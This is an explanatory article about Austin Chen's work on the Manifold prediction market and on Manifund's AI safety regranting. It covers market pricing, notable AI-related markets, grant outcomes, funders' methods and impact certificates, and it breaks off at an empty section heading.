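# Austin Chen on prediction markets, Manifund regranting and AI safety funding

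## Manifold, play-money prediction markets and forecasts about AI

Austin Chen is a software engineer who co-founded Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, and Manifund, a charity that funds AI safety and other projects and publishes its grantmaking as it happens. He worked at Google before starting Manifold in December 2021 with the brothers James and Stephen Grugett. In April 2024 he left Manifold to focus on Manifund. Both projects draw heavily on effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. AI safety funding is mostly philanthropic money for research, training and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm.

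In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens. If a share pays 1 when the event happens and sells for 0.69, the price implies a probability of 69%, because anyone who thinks the true figure is higher or lower can expect to profit by trading. The idea was decades old by 2021, and Manifold's three founders had no background in it when they pitched their version in a grant application to the blog Astral Codex Ten. On older sites, a small staff chose the questions and wrote strict rules for settling them, whereas on Manifold anyone could write a question and then decide its answer themselves.

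James Grugett, who wrote the launch announcement on behalf of all three, gave the example of a market on whether a date will go well. Friends bet, and after the date, the person who went on it pays out the winners. Grugett acknowledged that a creator could lie about the outcome and leave traders with no recourse. But letting creators decide outcomes also meant people could ask about things that matter to them and that no official source could settle, such as whether they will enjoy moving to Miami.

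### How a trade sets the price

Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes an early version of the site, in which the creator of a yes/no question pays 100 mana (the play money) to open it. The fee fills a pool of shares so that traders in a new market have something to trade against. A program called an automated market maker holds the pool and will buy or sell shares at any time, at a price set by a formula.

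Take a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares. The price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares, so the market opens at 100/200, or 50%. A trader now bets 50 mana on YES. The program turns the 50 mana into 50 YES and 50 NO shares, which carries no risk, since one share of each kind will always pay exactly 1 mana between them. The pool grows to 150 of each. The program then gives the trader enough YES shares, x, to bring the product of the two piles back to its starting value of 100 × 100:

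(150 − x) × 150 = 10,000, so x ≈ 83.3

That leaves 66.7 YES and 150 NO shares in the pool, and the price of YES is now 150/216.7, or about 69%. The trader has paid an average of 0.60 mana a share. If the answer is YES, she collects 83.3 mana, a profit of 33.3; if it is NO, she loses her 50. The open-source library *prediction_market* implements the same rule, and *Designing Prediction Markets* derives this constant-product rule from the requirement that the price per share of the next small purchase equal the displayed probability.

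Her winnings come out of the creator's 100 mana, which is therefore a subsidy for information. A larger subsidy makes the price harder to move. With 1,000 shares of each kind in the pool, the same 50-mana bet would move the price only to about 52%. Manifold's actual formula was slightly more general. It held a weighted geometric mean of the two piles constant, with weights that let a creator open the market at other probabilities, such as 20% or 90%. At 50%, this is equivalent to holding their product constant. Traders also paid the creator a fee, which would have been about 1.5 mana in this example.

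Before March 2022, Manifold used a pooled system in which each bettor's payout changed as others bet. Under the system that replaced it, a buyer of 83.3 shares knows from the start how much those shares will pay out.

### The case for play money

The founders' main argument for play money was that new users could trade as soon as they signed in, without a credit card. James Grugett wrote that prices would be accurate as long as some players were trying to win. Play money also had a legal advantage. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), a column by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes how the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, had turned down applicants who wanted to list contested kinds of event contracts for real money. Manifold's users could direct mana to charities but could not exchange it for cash, so Manifold could host a market on an election, a scientific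 paper or a stranger's love life without asking permission.

One objection to play-money markets is that people take less care when nothing is at stake. In its FAQ, Manifold responds by citing the prestige of trading well and the site's public record of calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their prices imply, so that those priced at 10% happen about a tenth of the time. Vincent Luczkow grouped Manifold's markets by their price halfway through their lives, compared each group's price with the share of its markets that resolved YES, and found a close match. James Grugett later noted that Manifold had placed in the 99.5th percentile of Astral Codex Ten's forecasting contest for 2022, but conceded that he too was worried by what happened the following year.

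These respectable results support the claim that play money can work, but they don't show that it works on any particular question. Calibration is an average over thousands of markets, and a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful, for example by giving every coin toss a 50% chance of heads. A market's usefulness depends largely on whether it attracts informed people who disagree. Manifold.love, a dating site that the company opened in late 2023, let users bet on who would get on with whom. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), Alexander found one such market with 32 mana in it, and another in which the woman concerned held every YES share. He thought this might be the site's best feature, as a deniable way to flirt, but it was close to worthless as forecasting.

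### Who knew about the extinction statement

Questions about AI had the opposite problem, since some traders knew the answer. On 20 May 2023 a user opened three markets on whether another well-recognized letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, was then collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was published on 30 May. A member of the Manifold team reconstructed the trading in *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement* (2023).

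Traders with no inside knowledge quickly pushed the May market down from its opening 50% to 10%. Then people who had seen the letter began to buy. Early on, bets of about 300 mana, which cost $3 to buy, caused visible spikes in the price. Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep collecting cheap shares, although in theory insiders should move a market to the correct price within minutes. They also flooded the comments with memes to make the market look like a joke. The site's top trader was 95% sure that someone had inside information but still put the chance of a May release at only 55%, and lost a lot of mana betting on NO. On the morning of publication, the price was at 59%. The writer Katja Grace, who had signed the statement and stayed up refreshing the page, then raised it to 92% with her first trade.

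By then the market's creator had asked Manifold to delete it, at the Center's request. Chen, who wasn't told which organization was asking, answered that Manifold had no policy of deleting markets for information-security reasons. The refusal was consistent with how he ran the company, which published its salaries and most of its working documents. He and the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand have discussed how that openness helped with recruiting and kept users engaged. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, was unhappy. He argued that an early leak could have put the statement in the news before the press materials were ready, and that a slightly better forecast of its release date was not worth that risk. Hendrycks seems right, since hardly anyone outside the affair could have acted on a more accurate price.

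### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Weiss (2023), in *Worldcoin's price seesaws as saga of former OpenAI CEO Sam Altman consumes Silicon Valley*, put the time at about 3 p.m. Eastern time. Five days later Altman was set to return. The episode was an almost ideal test for a site like Manifold, because its users followed AI closely and could open a new market within minutes of a rumor.

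The markets gave no warning of the firing. One on Altman's job had been open since September, and Alexander noted that its price held steady for weeks and then collapsed on the day. Few people knew the board's plans, and evidently none of them was trading. By the next day users had opened markets on who would run the company, what Altman would do and what he had done. Mira Murati, the interim chief, was the early favorite for the permanent job, and traders thought Altman was unlikely to return. Over the weekend, as reports of negotiations came out, a commenter in the forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023) quoted Manifold's odds as 50% that he would return and 38% that he would start another AI company. The commenter took these numbers as proof that the board had failed to think two steps ahead.

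On Sunday night the board named Emmett Shear interim chief executive. Manifold's prices did not fully reflect the appointment, which *Emmett Shear to be interim CEO of OpenAI* (2023) attributes to wording, since a question about the next permanent chief executive is different from one about the interim. Confidence in Altman's return sank low enough that one user bought YES at 11% in the longer-dated market *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI at the end of 2024?* The purchase of 20 mana, or about 20 cents, raised the displayed price to 12%. Another user explained that losing a few mana on NO was a cheap way to find out who the OpenAI insiders were. By September 2024, after Altman had returned, the price was 93%, and the market had 633 traders.

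Real-money markets give little reason to blame play money for what Manifold missed. On Polymarket, where people bet cryptocurrency, the price of Altman's return rose from 10% to 55% within 24 hours, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). The low was about 10% even though stakes were thousands of times larger than Manifold's. CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023) reported that one Polymarket trader held a position worth $44,777. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, claimed afterwards in *But can they predict which board members will survive the coming purge?* that its own traders had been bullish on Altman from the start apart from a few dips, but it was advertising itself. The questions on the three sites also differed slightly. A price near 10% may even have been reasonable on the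 Monday, when OpenAI had a new chief and Altman was apparently bound for Microsoft.

The biggest market of the crisis, with 1.7 million mana traded, was about why Altman had been fired, and it failed because of how it handled answers. Anyone could add an answer, and users added the same one in different words, so the probability of a single explanation was split among entries such as "being dishonest" and "being manipulative". The creator also promised to count every true answer as true, which rewarded people for writing answers too vague to be false. By early December, four of the top five answers were versions of one story, that Altman had maneuvered to remove a board member, Helen Toner, and the fifth was that nobody would find out. Alexander preferred a rival market with a fixed list of mutually exclusive answers whose payouts had to add up to 100%. Its weakness is that the true answer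 may be missing from the list, in which case all the probability goes to "Other".

Another market about the firing, *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?*, drew 526 traders and stood at 20% in September 2024. The creator was to resolve it by polling people he trusted, and had said only that these might include people at Constellation, an AI safety research center. One trader agreed with the argument for NO but sold 1,213 mana of NO because he didn't know who would be polled. He was right to sell for that reason, since the price was a forecast of the panel's opinion and only indirectly a forecast about AI risk.

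### Why a market on extinction misprices

Users also opened markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity, but prices in these markets can't measure the risk, because traders can collect only if humanity survives. Suppose the true risk by some date is 20% and the market price is 20 out of 100. A NO share costs 80 and pays 100 if humanity survives, so every NO holder who lives to collect makes a profit of 20. A YES share costs 20 and pays only if everyone is dead. Traders therefore buy NO and sell YES, and they have the same reason to do so when the price is 10, 5 or 1. This holds whether the true risk is 2% or 90%, because a trader pays for the probability of an event given that she is around to be paid, and for extinction that probability is zero.

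Real prices can stay above zero for reasons that have little to do with the risk, and such a price is not a probability. A NO bet that turns 80 mana into 100 returns about 2.3% a year over ten years and 0.3% a year over seventy-five, and few people will tie up their mana for that. Manifold's FAQ describes a daily loan of 2% of each bet, which frees some of that mana and would make it easier to push the price down. Some users may also hold YES for a few cents to express alarm.

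One remedy is to pay the pessimist first. At a 20% risk of extinction, and ignoring ordinary interest, $80 now is a fair exchange for $100 later if the world still exists. The pessimist can then spend the money before any extinction. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, when Caplan paid $100 up front in exchange for a larger repayment in 2030. But this kind of bet is a loan, so its price reflects interest rates and doubts about repayment as well as the risk of extinction.

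Another approach is to ask about steps on the way to extinction, which people will still be alive to settle. The Manifold team's post on the leaked statement leans toward this approach. Its author thought extinction was so hard to forecast partly because nobody was sure which factors would cause or prevent it, and wanted people to forecast those factors first. Such markets work normally, but somebody then has to judge how much each step matters, which no market does. A third approach is to settle the question by polling experts later, as the market on Altman's firing was meant to be settled, so traders forecast what the panel will believe.

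### Why Chen left

Chen announced his departure on 2 April 2024 in a Manifold question, *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* (Chen, 2024), which he promised to resolve two years later according to how he felt. Some of his reasons were typical of founders who prefer the early stages of a company. The product was stable, the work had shrunk to adjusting sign-up flows and a recommendation feed, and the company's goals had become daily users and the next round of investment. He also disliked seeing people get addicted to Manifold.

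Chen's other reasons concerned prediction markets themselves. He had come to them through futarchy, the proposal that a government or company should choose whichever policy the markets expect to work best, but had concluded that yes/no markets do not supply "enough bits of information to steer by". Taken literally, a bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. The trade worked through above, from 50% to 69%, removes about a tenth of a bit of uncertainty, and somebody first has to think up the question, word it and wait for traders. Wording is difficult because a precise question often leaves out what the asker cared about. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday: The Monkey's Paw Curls* gives the example of a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power. Its rules covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which might include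 missing a key meeting because he was stuck in an elevator for half an hour.

His second point was that the markets did not meaningfully guide what Manifold's own team did. The launch announcement had recommended sets of related markets for choosing between options, and the FAQ suggested them for running projects and large companies. Few organizations could have had easier access to prediction markets or more enthusiasm for them. This is the most damaging point in Chen's announcement. Asking more questions could answer the point about bits, but it is harder to explain away a company of believers not relying on its own tool. Still, a startup of a few people who talk all day may have less use for a market than a large firm where information doesn't spread easily.

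Chen also thought it likely that betting and forecasting would "be mostly up to AIs, not people", and that too little time was left to build a social network on the scale of Reddit. Manifold's software interface already let programs trade. But if Chen is right about AI, his complaint about bits is weaker. Manifold questions are limited by the human attention they need, and a program that can price ten thousand narrow questions overnight would supply the detail that one yes/no market lacks. Deciding what counts as an answer would still be hard, as it was in the market on why Altman was fired.

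### Manifold without its founders

Chen left just as the company was turning to real money. The wiki page *James Grugett* quotes Alexander as writing that Chen was leaving "not explicitly because of the pivot". Manifold planned to run as a sweepstakes, the model some online casinos use, in which a site gives away a second currency that winners can redeem for cash. The sweepstakes began in September 2024 and ended on 28 March 2025.

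In a letter to Manifold's investors, Stephen Grugett, who signed as chief executive, gave two reasons for shutting down sweepstakes. Sweepstakes had been a legally tested way around the ban on election and sports markets, but once the Trump administration relaxed the rules, exchanges such as Kalshi were better placed to profit. The more important reason, he wrote, was that few people used the feature. It made the site confusing, and users thought of Manifold as a play-money site. He also reported that sign-ups and usage had begun to rise for the first time in months, but this is weak evidence that the change helped, because it was so recent and he was writing to his investors.

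Under the new plan, Manifold would earn money from a job board and tournaments sponsored by companies that wanted to recruit its users, many of whom worked at AI laboratories and trading firms. With a team of three, Grugett meant to make the site the leading place for people to forecast AI. Chen had made nearly the opposite bet, that AIs would take over the forecasting.

Stephen Grugett also appears to have left Manifold, as Chen wrote in 2026 that all three original founders had gone. A March 2026 copy of the encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)* still names Grugett as chief executive, but such articles are often out of date, and Chen was in a better position to know because he had stayed on as an adviser when he gave up his own post.

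## Regranting: how Manifund lets experts fund AI safety projects

A researcher who wants to try an idea for six months, or three people starting a group, may need only a few thousand dollars, but they need it soon. In 2023, most large funders of AI safety waited for applications and were slow to answer them. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at the biggest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work in the field for a year or two.

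Chen had applied for money from effective altruist funders himself, and in a 2023 comment on the post launching Manifund's regranting program, he called the experience "awful to date". He complained of slow replies, scant feedback and clumsy websites. He made an exception for Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes many small grants to individuals, because Zhang had funded Manifold early on. Two years later, Chen wrote that a good regrant is like an angel investment in a startup, an early stake in people whom others undervalue.

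### The rounds since 2023

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide which grants to make. Manifund took the model from the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the crypto exchange FTX. The Future Fund gave away about $100 million in six months and considered regranting a promising way to find new people, but the fund ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

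Manifund's version opened in mid-2023 with about $2 million, of which one anonymous donor gave $1.5 million. Fourteen regrantors received between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Chen took a $50,000 budget so he would have to use the site as regrantors did. The regrantors were volunteers. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors, and Chen suspected that this had created bad incentives. One commenter warned that Manifund's regrantors might not spend much of their money, because it could be hard to get good groups to apply. Chen replied that this was among his main worries, because after a few weeks grants were coming more slowly than he had expected.

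Manifund has run the program every year since. Its public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, lists 331 grants to 201 projects as of mid-2026, totaling $5.1 million. Of this, $2.0 million came from the 2025 cycle and the remaining $3.1 million or so from grants made between mid-2023 and early 2025.

Manifund had raised $2.25 million for its 2025 regranting cycle when it announced the first ten regrantors. They included Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Joel Becker of METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Thirteen regrantors eventually took part. About half of the cycle's 146 grants were for $5,000 or less, many of them for travel or a few weeks of work, but a few large grants made up much of the money. Forethought, which studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, got $365,000 from five regrantors,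 18% of the total.

In 2026 Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million and preferably $5 million. The larger sum would pay for 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 newer ones with $50,000 each. Employees of AI laboratories had often been good regrantors, and many were now rich, so Manifund also invited people to fund their own budgets if they had at least $50,000 to give. The round seems to have filled slowly. *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a later Manifund post listing more than thirty names, still begins its offer of $50,000 budgets with "If we raise $2m".

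### From proposal to payment

Suppose a researcher wants $20,000 to test an idea. She posts a public proposal on Manifund's site. Often a regrantor who knows her work has already talked to her and suggested that she apply, as Nanda did with Forethought. The regrantor offers some or all of the money and publishes the reasons, and other regrantors can add to the offer. Manifund's staff then check that the project is genuine, legal and within the charity's mission. They can refuse a grant, but they don't rank it against others. If they approve it, the researcher signs an agreement and the money goes into an account on the site, from which she can withdraw it. In 2023 Manifund expected the steps after the first conversation to take less than two weeks. By 2025 it could get money for an urgent project into a bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation.

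The donor's gift goes to Manifund, a registered US charity, which matters for tax. Many wealthy donors keep their giving in donor-advised funds, accounts that usually pay out only to established charities. These funds usually can't pay a person changing careers directly, so Manifund acts as her fiscal sponsor, receiving the gift and passing it on. It asks donors for an extra 5% to cover its costs, or $5,000 on a budget of $100,000.

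Regranting saves time mainly by dropping the committee. A committee tends to reject a proposal that one member loves and three find odd, but a regrantor can fund it alone. Since no one else has to agree, a regrantor can also fund a friend's bad idea, so avoiding bad grants depends largely on who the regrantors are. Manifund looks for people who judge projects well, have at least five hours a month to spare and have contacts that other funders lack. It mostly avoids professional grantmakers, who can already get their favorite projects funded. Donors can also give more money to regrantors who have chosen well.

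### What the early grants led to

The smallest grants that Manifund counts as successes best show what regranting can do. In October 2023 Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, who was unsure whether to ask AI companies for access to their models. Long hadn't applied for funding, so a process that relied on applications would have missed him. The grant let him spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out a welfare evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

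Chen's best-known grant is even smaller, the $2,500 that Neuronpedia received through Manifund in July 2023 as its first funding. Neuronpedia began as an idea for a game and became a set of open-source tools that DeepMind and Anthropic have used to look inside AI models. In the same month Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, got $25,000 to continue his research for six months. He released SAE Lens, a software library for the same kind of research, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund credits these two grants to Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, a former hedge fund manager, together, but elsewhere it credits Bloom's to Abramovitch, so Neuronpedia's was presumably Chen's.

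In the 2025 cycle Chen made 30 grants totaling about $92,000, none above $10,000. The largest went to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk*, to AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, and to the incubator Civitech. He also gave $5,000 to a project on organ donation eligibility, $3,000 to an AI safety musical, and smaller sums to a pilot experiment on needing less sleep and a campaign against killing male chicks. These choices fit his view that regrantors should take chances on overlooked people, though a donor who cared only about AI safety might have objected to some of them.

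The results of the larger grants are harder to credit to regranting. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, received $335,000 from three regrantors in the second half of 2023. It has since grown from eight people to about forty and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But it already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and Manifund itself calls this example less exciting. Regranting's effect is clearer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. It was running on $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it about the same amount, its first outside funding. It now has five full-time staff.

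In January 2024, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gave $190,000 to a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate. The students paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and related fields. These questions became the WMDP benchmark, which researchers use to check whether they have made a model forget such knowledge.

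### The 53-fold return on Timaeus

Manifund's proudest example is Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It started as a six-month project led by Jesse Hoogland. In August 2023 four regrantors gave it $143,200, its first funding. The largest share came from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had mentored Hoogland and so knew things about him that other funders did not. SFF gave $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving added $3.5 million in 2025. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant.

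Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats this history as if Timaeus had been a startup. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but the estimate credits Timaeus with only 20% of the new money. It then divides that by everything Timaeus raised in 2023:

$160 million × 20% = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

$143,200 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

On this reckoning, one set of grants in 2023 was worth more than the whole $5.2 million that Manifund had put into regranting.

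Even on its own terms, the calculation is flawed because it ignores dilution. It assumes that each year's donations form one funding round and that every round sells the same share of the imaginary company. The company's total value then does grow 53-fold, but each round also issues new shares, which shrink the earlier investors' portion. If every round sold 20%, three later rounds would leave the 2023 donors with 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of their original portion. The regrantors' stake would then be worth about $3.9 million, less than $5.2 million. The headline claim holds only if each round sold less than about 12%. It also fails if Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit for Resolution, and the 20% credit used in the calculation was a guess.

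A larger problem is that a charity can raise money without making AI safer. The $160 million reflects what one funder expected of Resolution before it had done much. If Coefficient Giving was wrong, the regrants would still score 53. A startup's price can mislead in the same way, but a startup eventually has to earn revenue from customers, while a research charity may never face such a test.

Manifund also chose the example after it had succeeded, and with 201 projects, one may do extremely well by luck. Manifund can fairly answer that a few hits are supposed to make up for many failures, and the comparison does set this one hit against the cost of every grant. But to find out whether regrantors choose better than others, someone would have to compare all their 2023 grants with, say, the LTFF's from the same year.

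Timaeus might have found funding without the regrants. SFF gave it three times as much within months, and Jesse Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have got its later money anyway. Hoogland says the early money let the team start months sooner and the regrantors' public support helped persuade SFF and others. A head start of several months for a good research group seems well worth $143,200. That head start is a much more modest result than $7.6 million, but there is better evidence for it.

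### Grants that fit badly

Richardson also picked out three grants that he thought were a poor fit for regranting. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for a new benchmark. The details were confidential, so other funders could learn nothing from the proposal, and Epoch already had large backers. Richardson also feared that AI companies could use the benchmark to train stronger models. Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication, later named AI Frontiers, that his own center, CAIS, was starting. A donor who wanted to support CAIS could have given to it directly. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group. Richardson thought its leaders were too inexperienced for how fast it was growing.

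These grants totaled $550,000, more than a sixth of what regrantors had given by then. Two of the donors disagreed with him. Gleave pointed out that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money and was one of very few groups with any influence on EU AI policy. Hendrycks said it was too soon to judge a publication two weeks after its launch, and that his WMDP grant was similar but had had time to show results. This is a good reply, because it means the WMDP grant, one of Manifund's favorite successes, breaks the same rule as the publication grant it considered a poor fit.

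In signed notes in the review, Chen said he wasn't calling the grants bad, and that some recipients deserved much more money. His concern was whether regranting had moved money that would not have moved otherwise. He saw a pattern of large grants to established groups by a single, very busy regrantor, but he didn't want to turn it into a rule, since competent people are usually busy and a big bet is sometimes right. He also recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, which everyone thought were obviously good. Each regrantor hoped someone else would pay, so independent budgets can give regrantors a new reason to wait even though they avoid the delays of a committee.

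### How other funders decide

Regranting is tiny compared with the rest of AI safety funding. Most of the figures below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose numbers are partly estimates. The regranting figures come from Manifund's dashboard and cover its 2025 cycle.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Typical grant | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1.8 million on average | Professional staff |
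| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Rarely under $200,000 | Mostly donors, on its advice |
| SFF | $35 million | $390,000 on average | Funders, guided by recommenders' rankings |
| LTFF | About $3 million a year | $5,000 to $200,000 | Fund managers, by averaging scores |
| Manifund regranting | $2 million | $14,000 on average | One regrantor |

The LTFF is closest to regranting in size and purpose, but in 2026 it was in transition and warning of delays. It had also not published a report on its grants for a long time. Coefficient Giving keeps a public database of grants, but Manifund (2026) noted that the $160 million for Resolution was missing from it.

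SFF's method is the most unusual. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and helped build the system, explained it to Chen in mid-2026, in a recorded conversation that Chen published. Each recommender ranks the applicants in the order she would fund them, starting with who should get her first $10,000. The funders then decide which recommenders to trust with each further sum. Software can use the rankings to show a funder exactly which grants another million dollars would produce, before he decides whether to give anything. A Manifund donor instead chooses a person first and sees the grants later. SFF's method requires less trust, but applicants have to wait for the main round, which comes once a year. A few people can make faster "speculation grants" between rounds.

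Habryka still criticized SFF harshly. He called its management risk-averse and its application needlessly hard, and objected that every recommender had to read every application. He said that in the latest round SFF had suddenly barred speculation grants to advocacy groups, which held up between $3 million and $10 million. Chen agreed about the application, calling it the most complicated he had ever seen, but he praised SFF for giving unrestricted money and delivering speculation grants quickly.

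Habryka argued that an adviser like Longview, which depends on donors' trust, will recommend grants that look respectable and miss most of the good that money could do. Chen said he mostly agreed, and was puzzled that so many Anthropic employees planned to give through Longview. Habryka complained that Coefficient Giving's staff had stopped publishing their reasoning. He also doubted that anyone should be a full-time grantmaker, because full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund. Chen mostly agreed with this too, and said it was why he still liked regranting, where grantmakers spend most of their time on research or on building up the field.

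This is a good argument for part-time grantmakers but a weaker one for letting them decide alone, since SFF's recommenders can be working researchers too. Chen's ideal was closer to venture capital, with donors backing several funds and later giving more to those that had performed well. Habryka wanted a faster version of SFF. His earlier program, Lightspeed Grants, had promised applicants a good experience, but he now cared more about winning over donors. He hoped to pay out $10 million in August. The program that followed, Lightcone Commons, planned four rounds a year and set 23 October for its first recommendations, two months after applications closed, by which time a regrantor could have paid several grants.

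### More money than projects

By the time of this conversation, Chen no longer thought money was the main shortage. Students had been telling him that a flood of donations was coming and that they wanted to help direct it. He advised them to start projects that could use the money instead, because once donations are plentiful, the shortage is of "orgs, projects, people, and good ideas". He admitted that he stood to benefit from this advice, as he was about to launch an incubator for such projects. But Favaloro had reported a similar shortage from the funders' side. When Open Philanthropy looked for technical projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were both excellent and ready to start.

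Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since listed. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, but another $2 million for regranting still matters little by comparison. The program's value now depends on whether regrantors can find projects that the new donors would otherwise never see, or persuade people to start them.

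Funding for AI safety could also disappear. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) begins with the possibility that the leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspected that this would affect far more than the donations of AI lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation, since Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF, and Dustin Moskovitz, a main funder of Coefficient Giving, probably also have much of their wealth tied to AI. He wrote the questions in October for a strategy summit and later added comments from about five other people.

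The comments he collected were mixed. One person, though generally optimistic about AI companies, thought the chance of a crash was not that low, and if anything would have guessed higher than Claude's 10%. Another said some Anthropic employees believed a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, but did not vouch for that view. Someone also suggested, more reassuringly, that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled. One commenter thought a crash would probably also delay AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. Chen agreed, but raised the possibility of a government shutting down Anthropic in favor of a rival's AI, in which case safety groups would lose many of their donors while AI development continued.

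## Impact certificates, quadratic matching and the turn to for-profit founders

Regrantors have to guess which projects will turn out well. Chen originally planned for Manifund to let funders avoid this guess by paying for good work after seeing its results, and regranting began as something to do while the first results came in. But founders need money at the start, and investors can supply it by buying impact certificates, which are tradable shares in the credit for a project.

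Suppose a founder sells half of her certificate to investors for $10,000 and spends the money on the project. A year later, a funder judges the work worth $40,000 and buys the whole certificate, so the investors and the founder receive $20,000 each. If nobody buys it, the investors lose their money.

Paying $10,000 for a stake that may fetch $20,000 makes sense only if the chance of that sale is at least 50%. The price of a certificate is therefore a forecast, like a price on Manifold, but of a funder's later opinion. Investors who spot good projects end up with more to invest, and the funder pays nothing for failures. Chen and Scott Alexander took the idea from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares it to venture capital for charity.

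### The forecasting minigrants

Alexander wanted a small trial before using certificates in his main grants program. In early 2023, he and the Manifold team used the Astral Codex Ten post *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* to announce a $20,000 round for forecasting projects. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges, including Alexander and Chen, valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy its certificates at the median valuation.

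At those prices, which came to $21,125 in all, 17 of the 18 projects lost money for their investors. Alexander and Chen then decided to pay more than the median for two projects they especially liked. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, this raised the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Some of that money went to founders who had kept shares, so the totals don't show exactly how much the investors gained or lost.

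The best investment was in a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Its teacher, Max Morawski, expected about ten students and got 60. Benjamin Cosman had bought the whole certificate for $300 and sold it for $7,500. Morawski had kept no shares, so he earned nothing from the sale, and Alexander invited him to ask for money to cover some of his other expenses. The other two winners were OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for students, and Manifolio, a tool that works out how much to bet on Manifold. OPTIC's largest investor turned $3,306 into $6,072, and Manifolio's investors turned $4,000 into $6,900. These three projects received 83% of the payout.

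Alexander rated the trial four out of ten, mainly because he and Chen disagreed with the investors' choices. The investors spent the most, $8,000, on subsidizing real-money markets on Polymarket, which the judges saw little need for. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built from prediction markets, because its creator valued it at $20,000. He paid for it himself, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. Alexander pointed out that in an ordinary grants round, the creator could have asked for what the site cost to make.

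Chen's judging notes are more favorable to the idea. In *Austin's Scores* he recalled that the Base Rate Times had looked like a scam or too grandiose to him, and that he had doubted anyone promoting Manifolio's betting formula would finish a product. He later judged both to be among the three projects that had produced almost all the value. Paying after the results were in would have corrected his mistakes, although investors made one of them too. Chen also noticed that he was judging projects partly by what they had cost, which is a bad sign for a system meant to reward results.

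The hardest case was Devansh Mehta's attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. It was unfinished when the judges met, so they had to guess its prospects, as ordinary grantmakers do. Marcus Abramovitch, then Manifold's top-ranked trader, valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges gave all 18 projects together. The median valuation was $1,000. Alexander thought he had failed Mehta, and offered him and his main investor a choice between the $1,000 and a later valuation of up to $10,000. It may take much longer than six months to tell whether an AI safety research project has succeeded, so this problem would come up often.

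### Too few buyers

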